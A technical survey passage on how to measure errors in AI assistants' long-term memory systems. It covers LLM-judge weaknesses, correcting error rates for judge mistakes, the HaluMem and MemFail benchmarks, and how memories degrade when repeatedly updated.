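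*Memory Is a Derivation* tested this with 70 sets of four constructed examples. The examples in each set varied in whether the evidence was close together or spread across the conversation, and in whether it established the memory. The researchers kept the memories and the amount of text the same. Across the experiments, they used Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as judges. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid memories if it judged each one as a whole, and 11.4% if it also received a list of the parts to check.

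In a follow-up test, the researchers replaced the scattered, plausible evidence for invalid memories with irrelevant text of the same length in the same positions. Qwen's acceptance rate fell from 88.4% to 10.1% when it judged whole memories, and from 88.4% to zero when it used the list of parts. Length and distance stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference. Qwen seems to accept a false combination because the facts in it are real. Valid memories often need facts from several places, but a judge that finds several true facts is more likely to accept an invented connection between them. The researchers call this the distributed-evidence paradox.

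The researchers constructed these examples, so the result shows the judge's weakness more clearly than how often it matters. A tester can check for this weakness by including a few memories that join two true facts with a link the user never stated.

### Judging the whole memory or each claim

Many tools for checking AI-written text split it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them separately. This makes errors easier to locate, but it fails on the memories that matter here.

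Splitting a memory into separate claims can remove the causal link between them. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" and "The user moved to Boston and has a new job" can both be split into the same two claims, that the user moved to Boston and that the user has a new job. If the judge receives only those claims and the evidence, it will give both memories the same score. Improving the judge can't fix this, because the causal link is missing from its input.

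*Memory Is a Derivation* compared several methods on 512 constructed memories, giving each method the same evidence. The table shows how many unsupported relations each method detected and how many valid memories it kept when their support came from several passages.

| Method | Qwen: unsupported relations detected | Qwen: valid memories kept | Gemma: unsupported relations detected | Gemma: valid memories kept |
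|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole memory | 60.8% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Atomic claims, one at a time | 16.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about who did what | 39.2% | 56.4% | 97.5% | 20.5% |
| Every required part, one at a time | 29.1% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
| Claims and links written out, judged together | 59.5% | 94.9% | Not reported | 0% |

Llama detected 59.5% of unsupported relations when it judged whole memories and none when it judged atomic claims. The researchers tested it only on the first two methods.

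Atomic claims did worst at detection on all three models, which is strong evidence against using them. No method was as clearly the best. Writing out the claims and links worked well on Qwen, but with the same method Gemma rejected all 39 valid memories that needed support from several passages. When the researchers put equal effort into improving each method's prompt, the best method differed between models.

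The prompt for the whole-memory judge also included the instruction that support for each side of a relation does not establish the relation. Without this instruction, a judge asked only whether a memory is accurate could do worse.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged true events in summaries of books and television episodes so that they told a false story. They scored each method of checking the summaries by how well it ranked true ones above false ones, with 50 being chance. A claim-by-claim method using GPT-4o mini scored 50.45, while the same model judging whole summaries did better but was still weak, at 64.23.

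How a tool splits the text matters as much as whether it splits it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a main claim together with its qualifiers, such as a time, place or cause. For example, "the user moved to Boston" would be the main claim, and "because of the new job" would be a qualifier that the judge can mark as wrong by itself. On 157 AI-written biographies, its scores were closer to human scores, on average, than those of two earlier methods. Biographies differ from memories, but the format would suit an audit that needs to report which part of a memory failed the check.

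Splitting claims also works better when each part has its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved fact-checking on one dataset when the judge received separate evidence for each part. Repeating the same evidence for every part made almost no difference on that dataset and worsened results on another. DerivAudit's comparison repeated the same evidence for every part, so it may understate how well careful splitting works. In a separate DerivAudit test of 235 examples, the researchers supplied the correct split and the correct evidence, and checking atomic claims detected 55.5% of unsupported memories, the most of the three methods tried.

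Splitting a memory into parts is still the right way to define what a supported memory must satisfy, and a person can apply that definition directly. A judge model should be given the full memory along with any list of parts, and the list should include the links between the parts. However, judge models can start to reject valid memories when a longer list gives them more true details to check.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

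The share of stored memories that a judge labels unsupported can be far from the true share, even if the judge is fairly good.

Suppose 5% of memories are unsupported, and the judge flags 80% of those (its catch rate) and 10% of the supported ones (its false-flag rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

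The judge flags 135 memories, or 13.5%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and 95 of those flags are wrong. There are so many supported memories that a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones. A developer who deleted every flagged memory would lose more than two supported memories for each unsupported one.

With the same judge, the reported rate is too high when fewer than a third of memories are unsupported and too low when more are. The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. If a developer cuts the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 17% to 13.5%.

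A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, reverses the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits error rates:

**true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)**

In the example this is (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 5%.

The two rates in the formula have to come from human labels. People should label a sample of memories as supported or unsupported without seeing the judge's answers. The catch rate is the share of unsupported memories that the judge flagged, and the false-flag rate is the share of supported memories that it flagged. The sample has to include memories the judge didn't flag, because otherwise it would leave out every unsupported memory the judge missed and the catch rate would look perfect.

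*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these labels. When errors are rare, most of that uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate. In the example, 100 human-labelled supported memories would give a 95% interval of roughly 8 percentage points either side of 5%, even if the judge had scored an unlimited number of memories. That interval includes zero, so the data would be consistent with no unsupported memories. With 1,000 such labels, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. Memories about the same user tend to share errors, so a tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole users instead of single memories.

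*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a different field, to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. The researchers used 164 pairs of comments labelled by people to estimate the judge's catch rate at 87.1% and its false-flag rate at 3.2%. If the judge flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula would give a negative number, so they set the estimate to zero. In a memory audit, a zero of this kind means that the error rate can't be distinguished from the judge's false flags, so the profile may still contain errors.

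### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, so a judge that barely separates good memories from bad ones gives very unstable estimates. The 80% catch rate in the example is generous. On the real memories in DerivAudit, the three judge models caught between 11% and 41% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method.

If such a judge flags few errors, the true error rate may still be high, because the judge may miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

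Labels collected for one memory system may also give the wrong correction for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of errors changes, as long as the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition on exam answers from two models and found that the rates can differ widely between models. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's catch rate and its false-flag rate was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models produced a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

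Memory systems are likely to have this problem, because different systems make different kinds of error. A judge may easily catch an invented job but miss an invented reason for a move. If one system mostly invents facts and another mostly invents links between facts, the judge will catch a different share of each system's errors, so each system needs its own human labels. Fiedler also tested PPI++, an alternative that starts from the error rate in a human-labelled sample of the system's output and uses the judge to refine it. PPI++ performed better in simulations when the judge was weak.

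Human labels have errors too. The 4% disagreement between people and DerivAudit's labels is small compared with an unsupported rate of about 20%. If only 5% of a system's memories were unsupported, the same disagreement would be almost as large as the unsupported rate itself.

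## Measuring errors when memories are extracted

Checking whether each stored memory is supported doesn't reveal what a system has missed. To find omissions, a tester needs a list of what the system should have stored. For the HaluMem benchmark, Chen and colleagues wrote long conversations for invented users and listed the "reference memories" that a good system should extract from each session. *Route to Remember* (2026), a study of how assistants can choose between kinds of memory, used HaluMem as its main test, partly because it scores a system after every session instead of once at the end.

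### Twenty invented users

Chen and colleagues built the data in six stages:

1. Rules turn a short character sketch into a user profile, and GPT-4o refines it. One user, Martin Mark, is a 29-year-old healthcare director in Columbus who likes Labradors and dislikes snakes.
2. A plan sets out how the user's job, health and relationships will change. Tastes change separately, at random.
3. The plan becomes a series of dated events. Martin spends time with a friend's Golden Retriever, for example, and comes to prefer that breed.
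4. Each event yields a session summary and a list of memories. Every memory has a type and an importance between 0 and 1, and an updated memory keeps a link to the version it replaces.
5. A language model writes the full dialogue and works in distractors, which are false but plausible statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user does not confirm. It then checks the listed memories against the finished dialogue.
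6. The last stage produces 3,467 questions for testing the assistant's answers.

The remark that the Leeds user is vegetarian would be a distractor. HaluMem has 2,648 of them, about one for every 11 exchanges.

The shorter version, HaluMem-Medium, contains 30,073 exchanges, with about 69 sessions and 160,000 tokens per user. It lists 14,948 memories: 9,116 about the user's traits and circumstances, 4,550 about events and 1,282 about relationships. The total probably includes the distractors, because these three types add up to it exactly and the dataset's documentation by Chen and colleagues lists "interference" as one possible source of a memory. If so, a system should store 12,300 of them.

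HaluMem-Long keeps the same users, memories and distractors but adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. The added dialogue consists of general questions and answers, such as who Thomas Edison was or how to solve a geometry problem, and appears both within existing sessions and in new ones. A good system should store much the same memories about Martin from both versions.

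### Scoring one session at a time

The tester feeds each user's sessions to the memory system in date order. After every session that has reference memories, the tester retrieves everything the system extracted from that session and scores it before continuing. Scoring only at the end could miss a false memory that a later update had overwritten.

GPT-4o is the judge. It looks for each reference memory among the stored ones to find omissions, and compares each stored memory with the dialogue and the reference memories to find false ones.

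Measuring extraction errors requires a list of what a system stored from a given session. Zep, a memory system that tracks facts over time in a graph, has no function that returns such a list. Its closest function returns only recent memories, so Chen and colleagues could not score Zep's extraction. Memobase, which builds user profiles, also lacks the function, but they ran it on their own machines and read its database directly. ChatGPT's summary page would not provide the list that these measurements need.

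### Six scores and a small case

HaluMem reports six scores for extraction:

- *Recall* is the share of reference memories that the stored memories fully cover.
- *Weighted recall* gives half credit for partial coverage and counts important memories more heavily.
- *Accuracy* is the average mark over all stored memories, with 1 for fully supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported.
- *Target precision* is the same average, but only over stored memories that match the subject matter of the reference memories.
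- *False memory resistance* is the share of distractors that the system did not store.
- *F1* combines recall and target precision into one number: **2 × recall × target precision ÷ (recall + target precision)**.

Suppose a session has 8 reference memories and a system stores 10. Five are right, and each covers a different reference memory. One is half right and partly covers a sixth reference memory. The other four are false and are about subjects the reference memories don't mention. Now suppose the system stores 36 more false memories like those four.

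| Score | 10 stored memories | 46 stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy | 5.5 ÷ 10 = 55% | 5.5 ÷ 46 = 12% |
| Target precision | 5.5 ÷ 6 = 91.7% | 91.7% |
| F1 | 74% | 74% |

The profile is now mostly false, but F1 has not changed because neither of the two scores it combines counts false memories on unlisted subjects. Tuning a system for F1 therefore gives a developer no reason to prevent them.

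Target precision catches some false memories. The judge matches stored memories to reference memories by topic, such as "residence" or "food preference", and ignores whether the details agree. If the user lives in York according to the reference memories and the system stores "Lives in Leeds", the topics match, so the false memory counts against target precision. If all four false memories in the first run had been of this kind, target precision would have been 55% and F1 about 59%.

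Recall also misses some errors, because the judge is instructed to ignore extra memories and, if stored memories conflict, to give the best score that any of them would earn. A system that stored both "Lives in York" and "Lives in Leeds" would get full marks for the user's home city if either was correct.

### What four systems scored

Chen and colleagues tested the 2025 design of Mem0, Memobase, Supermemory (which combines document search with memories about the user) and MemOS, from the company MemTensor. They also tested a version of Mem0 that stores memories in a graph, and it scored similarly to the ordinary version.

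| System | Version | Memories stored | Recall | Accuracy | Target precision | False memory resistance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | Medium | 71,793 | 74.1% | 59.6% | 86.3% | 44.9% | 79.7% |
| Mem0 | Medium | 16,291 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Supermemory | Medium | 22,551 | 41.5% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Memobase | Medium | 17,081 | 14.6% | 32.3% | 92.2% | 80.8% | 25.1% |
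| MemOS | Long | 99,462 | 81.9% | 43.8% | 82.3% | 28.9% | 82.1% |
| Supermemory | Long | 77,134 | 53.0% | 29.7% | 85.8% | 36.9% | 65.5% |
| Memobase | Long | 11,795 | 6.2% | 25.6% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 11.6% |
| Mem0 | Long | 2,433 | 3.2% | 46.0% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 6.2% |

On Medium, three of the four systems missed more than half of the reference memories. The fourth, MemOS, missed a quarter, but it stored nearly six memories for every one it should have stored.

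Supermemory's results show the flaw in F1 on real data. It stored more than three times as many memories on Long as on Medium and its accuracy fell by half, yet its F1 rose by nearly nine points. MemOS also gained F1 while losing accuracy. If F1 used accuracy instead of target precision, Supermemory's score would fall from 49% on Medium to 38% on Long, and MemOS's from 66% to 57%. The four systems would still rank in the same order on each version.

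Mem0, by contrast, extracted 85% fewer memories from Long than from Medium, even though Long contains all of Medium's personal dialogue. Chen and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that such systems need to handle irrelevant information better. Mem0's processing time also fell from 46 hours to under 12, although Long has about six times as much text. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the smaller number of memories, but a tester who saw a drop this large should first rule out failed calls and cut-off inputs.

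Weighted recall was higher than plain recall for every system. Mem0 on Medium, for example, had a weighted recall of 65.0% and a plain recall of 42.9%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems prioritise important memories. However, weighted recall also gives half credit for partial coverage, which raises the score even if the systems don't favour important memories. In the small case above, if all reference memories were equally important, weighted recall would be 68.8% and plain recall 62.5%.

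### The memories that match no reference memory

HaluMem doesn't report the quality of the stored memories that target precision leaves out, but the published figures are enough to work it out. For Mem0 on Medium:

- All 16,291 stored memories averaged 0.6086, for a total of about 9,915 marks.
- The 10,556 that matched reference memories averaged 0.8626, for about 9,106 marks.
- The other 5,735 therefore earned about 809 marks between them, an average of 0.14.

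Because the only possible marks are 0, 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.14 means that between 72% and 86% of those memories scored zero. The same calculation gives averages of 0.14 for MemOS, 0.11 for Supermemory and 0.04 for Memobase.

HaluMem's judge may accept anything that the dialogue establishes, even if the reference memories leave it out. For example, if Martin mentions a cousin whom the reference memories omit, a true memory about that cousin should still get full marks. Most of the memories that scored zero should therefore be unsupported rather than true but unlisted.

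That conclusion depends on GPT-4o having followed its instructions, and the results for Long cast some doubt on whether it did. On Long, Supermemory stored 52,651 memories that matched no reference memory, with an average score of about 0.04. Many probably came from the inserted questions about history and mathematics. A memory saying that the user asked about Thomas Edison would be irrelevant, but the dialogue would support it. Either Supermemory distorted most of this material or GPT-4o marked it down for being off topic. Reading a hundred or so of these memories would show which happened.

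A memory can also lose marks for drawing on more than one session. The judge receives the dialogue that the reference memories belong to, so if a system correctly merges a new fact with one from an earlier session, the older fact may look unsupported.

The half marks also make it harder to tell how many memories are safe to rely on. Mem0's accuracy of 60.9% includes half marks for memories that were only partly right, so it can overstate the share that were fully supported. When matching and non-matching memories are considered separately, that share must lie between 47% and 61%. By the all-or-nothing standard, the judge therefore found fault with between 39% and 53% of the memories Mem0 stored.

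### A high resistance score can mean an empty profile

False memory resistance is the share of distractors that a system does not store, so a system that stores nothing scores 100%. On Long, Mem0 stored so little that it left out most of the assistant's false remarks. It had the best resistance of the four systems, 87.65%, and the worst recall, 3.23%.

It is more informative to compare how often a system stores distractors with how often it stores reference memories.

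| System | Reference memories stored, Medium | Distractors stored, Medium | Reference memories stored, Long | Distractors stored, Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 81.9% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Only MemOS stored true facts more often than false remarks. Mem0 on Medium stored the two at almost the same rate, as if it didn't distinguish what users said about themselves from the assistant's false remarks about them. The comparison is a little harsh, because recall requires full coverage and HaluMem's formula doesn't specify how much of a distractor must be stored to count. Even so, MemOS seems to distinguish the two best, although it has the worst resistance score on both versions.

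The accuracy score can't stand in for this comparison, because its judge may accept a distractor as supported.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The way HaluMem's users talk makes extraction fairly easy. In the published sample, a user named Martin opens a session by mentioning his job title, his employer and the effect of the work on his mental health. Few people give an assistant that much information in one message, and real conversations contain more hints, jokes and questions asked on behalf of others. With only 20 users, a few unusual profiles could also shift a score. The frequency of distractors is artificial too, so the share that a system stores is a poor guide to how many such memories a real user would accumulate.

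Eight people reviewed 700 sessions, over half of Medium, and judged 95.7% of the listed memories and questions correct. If the same error rate applies to all 12,300 memories that a system should store, about 530 of them are wrong, and a system that extracts faithfully will lose recall on them. That is too few to affect the gap between MemOS and Mem0, but enough to make the 0.4-point difference in F1 between Mem0 and Supermemory meaningless. The reviewers didn't check whether the lists were complete, so nobody knows how many important facts are missing.

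The review did not cover GPT-4o's marks either. Chen and colleagues give no catch rate or false-flag rate for the judge, so nobody can correct the accuracy figures for its mistakes. The judge's instructions include warnings about negation, quantities, time and subjects, but not about doubts, conditions or links between facts. The judge sees the whole memory but looks for support fact by fact. For both reasons, its accuracy scores probably miss some lost qualifiers and unstated relations.

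Several of the benchmark's authors, including one of its two lead authors, work at MemTensor, the company that makes the top-ranked system, MemOS. This is a good reason to want an independent rerun, which the public code and data make possible, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results, which also show that MemOS resists distractors poorly.

### Scores for newer systems

The highest extraction scores come from the same company. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models specifically to extract memories. The larger model can also search earlier memories, wait for missing information or ignore small talk. The paper reports 96.57% recall and an F1 of 98.21% on Medium. If it used HaluMem's F1 formula, target precision must have been about 99.9%.

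Scores that high depend as much on the test as on the system. If 4.3% of the reference memories are wrong, a perfectly faithful system should reach a recall of only about 95.7%. Higher recall means that either the system reproduces mistakes in the reference memories or the judge is lenient. Four of the six people behind MemReader also worked on HaluMem. In training, the MemReader team rewarded the larger model for memories that a judge found correct, complete and free of invention when compared with reference memories. These goals are sensible but close to what HaluMem measures, and the model may do less well on other kinds of conversation.

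*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 86.77% on Medium and 85.84% on Long for its system, MOSAIC. On Long, however, some earlier systems beat MOSAIC on both accuracy and resistance to distractors, which F1 alone does not show.

*TRUSTMEM* reports a recall of 56.73% and an F1 of 69.45% on Medium. It describes this as 12 points better than the strongest earlier result, Mem0's, but MemOS had already reached 79.7%. It also found that AtomMem had the highest accuracy of the systems it compared but missed most of the useful memories, so accuracy alone can mislead as badly as F1.

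Some published comparisons use the wrong figures. In its memory accuracy column, which it describes as penalising hallucinations and factual errors, *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) lists Mem0 at 86.26% and Supermemory at 90.32%. Those are their target precision scores, and their accuracy in HaluMem was about 61%. A reader would conclude that Mem0 lost about 14% of the available marks to false content, when it lost about 39%. The table's completeness column also mixes weighted recall for MemOS with plain recall for Mem0 and Supermemory, which makes MemOS look further ahead than it was.

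*NLPG* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own instructions, repeats the accuracy mistake. It also compares results from a few held-out users with scores for Mem0 and Supermemory that match those for the full dataset. Its test had 164 questions, about as many as HaluMem has for a single user. Even a correctly copied score may not be comparable if the judge model has changed. *MemGuard*, for example, used GPT-4.1 to judge its own results but took the other systems' scores from evaluations judged by GPT-4o.

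The HaluMem results for Mem0 also come from a version that the company has replaced. Mem0's *Memory Evaluation* page reports the new algorithm's results on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM, three benchmarks that score answers. Testing the new algorithm on HaluMem would be useful too, because the benchmark's distractors would show how it handles false statements by the assistant.

### MemFail

A low HaluMem score shows that a system extracts memories badly but reveals little about which kinds of text cause the errors. MemFail, the benchmark that includes Thorne and his clockwork automatons, uses short texts that each target one weakness. Garg and colleagues used it to test the memory systems Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. They had each system store a text in one conversation and asked about it in another.

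The judge, GPT-5-mini, receives the question, the correct answer, the memories that retrieval selected and everything else in the store. For each fact that the answer needs, it works through four checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the store contain any trace of the fact? If not, MemFail records a storage error.
2. Do the critical details survive? If not, it records a summary error.
3. Did retrieval select the memory?
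4. Did the model use the memory correctly?

The judge needs to see the whole memory store to tell extraction errors from retrieval errors. Amara, for example, writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Retrieval selected a memory that she does so "only during certain visits to places", and the model gave a vague answer. A judge who saw only that memory would conclude that the system had failed to store the hometown condition. But the condition was elsewhere in the store, so the error was in retrieval and a better extraction prompt would not have helped.

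Two of MemFail's tasks mainly exposed faults in extraction. The harder version of the conditional-rules task spreads each rule over three separate sentences and never uses words such as "if" or "only when". One text mentions that Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside teacups, later that childhood keepsakes make him nostalgic, and later still that the ritual tends to return in those moods. All four systems compressed these texts too much and either changed the rule or dropped the details that mattered.

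The other task uses profiles of 10 to 15 sentences, each containing four or five unusual facts. Three systems stored these facts but lost details. Mem0 often left facts out because its language model did not make enough separate calls to store everything in a long text. Mem0 handled single sentences well, so a developer using its older design could try giving it shorter passages, although Garg and colleagues did not test this.

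They had also expected systems to mistake compatible facts for contradictions, for instance by replacing a liking for pizza with a liking for ramen, but retrieval turned out to be a bigger problem. When users had several preferences of the same kind, most systems stored them but failed to find them all when a question needed the full set.

People checked 364 of the judge's classifications and agreed with 98.4% of them. All six disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as storage and summary errors. The difference between those two is unclear even in MemFail's own examples. MemFail reports a summary error when a memory leaves out that Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only if someone offers him black tea, but a storage error when a memory leaves out that a pet called Pixel watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill. The combined number of storage and summary errors is therefore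 more reliable than either number alone.

MemFail starts from the facts an answer needs, so it finds omissions and distortions but not inventions. To count inventions, a tester has to check each stored memory against the conversation.

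## Measuring errors when memories are updated

A memory that was correct when the assistant wrote it can become wrong later. In the Leeds example, the user's profile contains "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds", and she then says she has dropped the plan. After a correct update, the profile states the new fact completely and accurately, and nothing in it suggests that the old one still holds. The assistant can replace the old memory or keep it and mark it as outdated.

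The table shows what the profile might contain about the plan after that session.

| Memories about the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| "Has dropped the plan to apply for a job in Leeds" | Correct update |
| "Was turned down for a job in Leeds" | Wrong change |
| "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds" | Missed change |
| Both "Is thinking of applying for a job in Leeds" and "Has dropped the plan to apply for a job in Leeds" | Old and new versions side by side |
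| None | Old memory deleted, new fact missing |

When a system stores both the old and new versions of a memory, the harm depends on which ones it retrieves. If it retrieves only the old one, the assistant may ask how an application is going when it is already over. Mem0's 2026 design keeps both on purpose, so testers should check the versions' dates and ranking instead of counting every pair as an error.

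### How HaluMem scores an update

HaluMem marks 3,122 of its reference memories as updates. After a session that contains an update, the tester fetches the ten stored memories most relevant to the correct new version. GPT-4o receives those ten along with the correct new version and the old one, and chooses a label:

- *Correct*: the ten memories contain everything in the new version, key details such as dates and names match, and the system has replaced the old version or marked it as outdated.
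- *Hallucination*: the system has stored a new memory on the subject, but it contains a factual mistake or contradicts the correct version.
- *Omission*: the system has stored no new memory on the subject, or has stored one that lacks key information.
- *Other*: the update failed in some other way.

The correct, hallucinated and omitted update rates are each the number of updates with that label divided by the number of updates that should have happened. If a system deletes the Leeds plan without storing the change, as Mem0's 2025 DELETE operation would, the update therefore counts as omitted.

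HaluMem does not separately report how often a system keeps both the old and new versions of a memory. Chen and colleagues list version conflicts among the typical update hallucinations, but they instruct the judge to label an update a hallucination only if the new memory contains a mistake. If the profile contains both Leeds memories, the new one is accurate and complete, so "other" is the only label that fits. Yet on HaluMem-Medium the three published rates add up to almost exactly 100% for every system, which leaves room for about one "other" update per system. Either the systems almost never kept both versions, or GPT-4o gave such cases a different label, quite possibly "correct". The old version may also have been missing from the ten memories that GPT-4o saw. Checking a few dozen of the updates marked "correct" against the whole memory store would settle the question.

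### Why hallucination rates near 1% mislead

These are the results on Medium. The last column excludes omissions and gives hallucinated updates as a share of correct and hallucinated updates combined.

| System | Correct | Hallucinated | Omitted | Hallucinated ÷ (correct + hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| Zep | 47.3% | 0.42% | 52.3% | 0.9% |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 0.45% | 74.0% | 1.7% |
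| Supermemory | 16.4% | 1.15% | 82.5% | 6.6% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% | 9.6% |

When Memobase stored a complete new version of a memory, that version was wrong about one time in ten, compared with one in 150 for MemOS. The two systems' published hallucination rates are similar because Memobase completed so few updates that it had little opportunity to get one wrong. Chen and colleagues also warn that rates below 2% don't show that a system suppresses hallucinations well, because very few cases reach the update stage.

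On HaluMem-Long, the version padded with irrelevant dialogue, Mem0 had a hallucination rate of 0.03%, the lowest in the benchmark, but it missed 98.5% of the updates.

The recomputed rates have weaknesses too. Memobase's 9.6% rests on about 17 wrong updates out of 180, so the true figure could easily be from 6% to 15%. Memobase was also at a disadvantage because its software limits retrieved text by length, and the testers set that limit at 250 tokens instead of fetching ten memories. The last column also leaves out incomplete updates, which count as omissions.

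### How a missed fact becomes a missed update

Chen and colleagues blame most of the omissions on extraction. If the assistant never stored the job idea, it has no memory to change when the user drops it. Extraction can also fail later, when the assistant has stored the idea correctly but misses the user's remark that she has given it up. In both cases, the update step may correctly process everything it receives.

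The scores only partly support this explanation. MemOS had the best recall at extraction and the most correct updates, and Memobase had the worst of both. But on Medium, Mem0 and Supermemory recalled almost the same share of reference memories, about 42%, and Mem0 made about 50% more correct updates. On Long, Supermemory's recall was more than 11 points higher than on Medium, but its rate of correct updates rose by less than one point. Something other than extraction must be limiting Supermemory's updates, perhaps the update step or the search for the ten memories.

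The omission rate also combines two very different outcomes for the user. An assistant that stored neither version has no memory of the plan, while one that stored only the old version has an outdated memory and may act on it. A tester can separate these cases by checking, before each session, whether the store contains the version that is about to change.

HaluMem's update scores cover only the changes that should have happened. If the assistant records the dropped plan correctly but deletes Ana's nut allergy in the same step, the update still counts as correct, and the deletion goes unnoticed unless a later question depends on the allergy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, tested ChatGPT by hand in August 2024 and found that it tended to overwrite crucial information as a chat went on. OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature, so the finding applies to an earlier version, but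 any system that can rewrite or delete memories could make the same error. Evaluators can catch such errors by saving a copy of the store before and after each session, listing every difference, and checking that the conversation justifies each one.

### What repeated rewriting does

A system may rewrite the same memory many times, and each rewrite starts from the previous one. If every rewrite had a 5% chance of dropping the words "thinking of" from the Leeds memory, the chance of losing them within ten rewrites would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. HaluMem scores each update separately, so its error rate can be low even if errors accumulate in a profile over many updates.

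The most detailed experiments on this concern an AI agent's notes on how to solve tasks, not facts about a user. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had models turn solved problems into short written lessons and revise the lessons as more problems arrived. In the main test they used 19 puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles and tried them again. With lessons written from all the puzzles in one pass, it solved 18. With lessons revised after every puzzle, it was down to 10 by the tenth round. (The abstract puts the failure rate at 54%, but in the results that is roughly the success rate.)

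Those figures come from a single run. Over ten repeats, accuracy averaged 70.0% when the model handled the puzzles as a batch and 55.8% when it revised its lessons one puzzle at a time. The gap remained but was much smaller, and the batch method also did harm. Some of the fall from 100% was to be expected, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, perhaps with some luck. This selection can't explain the difference between the two methods, which used the same puzzles, or the result on a larger set of 33, where accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth.

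Zhang and colleagues then restricted the changes GPT-5.4 could make to its lessons during 400 updates and tested it on new puzzles. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
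| Keep the solved examples unaltered | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites raised the score by 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons were leading the model to write bad new ones. That second benefit disappeared when the model handled eight puzzles at a time and so made fewer updates. Using the unaltered examples worked best, and accuracy did not decline as more of them accumulated.

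Deletion produced a gain, although Mem0 has stopped deleting memories automatically. The gain may not carry over to user profiles, because an outdated fact about a user can still answer a question about the past, whereas a bad lesson about puzzles is useless.

The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and all of them fell from their best score in at least one setting. Mem0 lost between 2.6 and 20 points, depending on the task and model. Because these losses are measured from each system's best score, they can't be negative, so chance alone would produce some of the smaller ones.

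Evidence on memories drawn from conversations is more alarming but less controlled. *Memory Is a Derivation* followed such memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. It counted timing errors, in which the date or time of an event was changed, and plan-or-fact errors, in which the status of something as planned, uncertain or done was changed.

| Model and error | At extraction | By round 4 |
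|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, plan or fact | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, plan or fact | 12.0% | 92.6% |

According to the paper, these trends are descriptive, not causal. The memories studied, the number of passages they cited and the settings of the model that wrote them also varied between rounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from rewriting. To measure the effect of rewriting more cleanly, a tester can put a fixed set of memories through the update step ten times with the same model and prompt. If the conversations used in the test contain nothing new about the user, any change in meaning is an error.

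### Update questions that score only answers

Most benchmarks don't look at the stored memories. They tell the assistant one thing, later tell it another, and ask which is true now.

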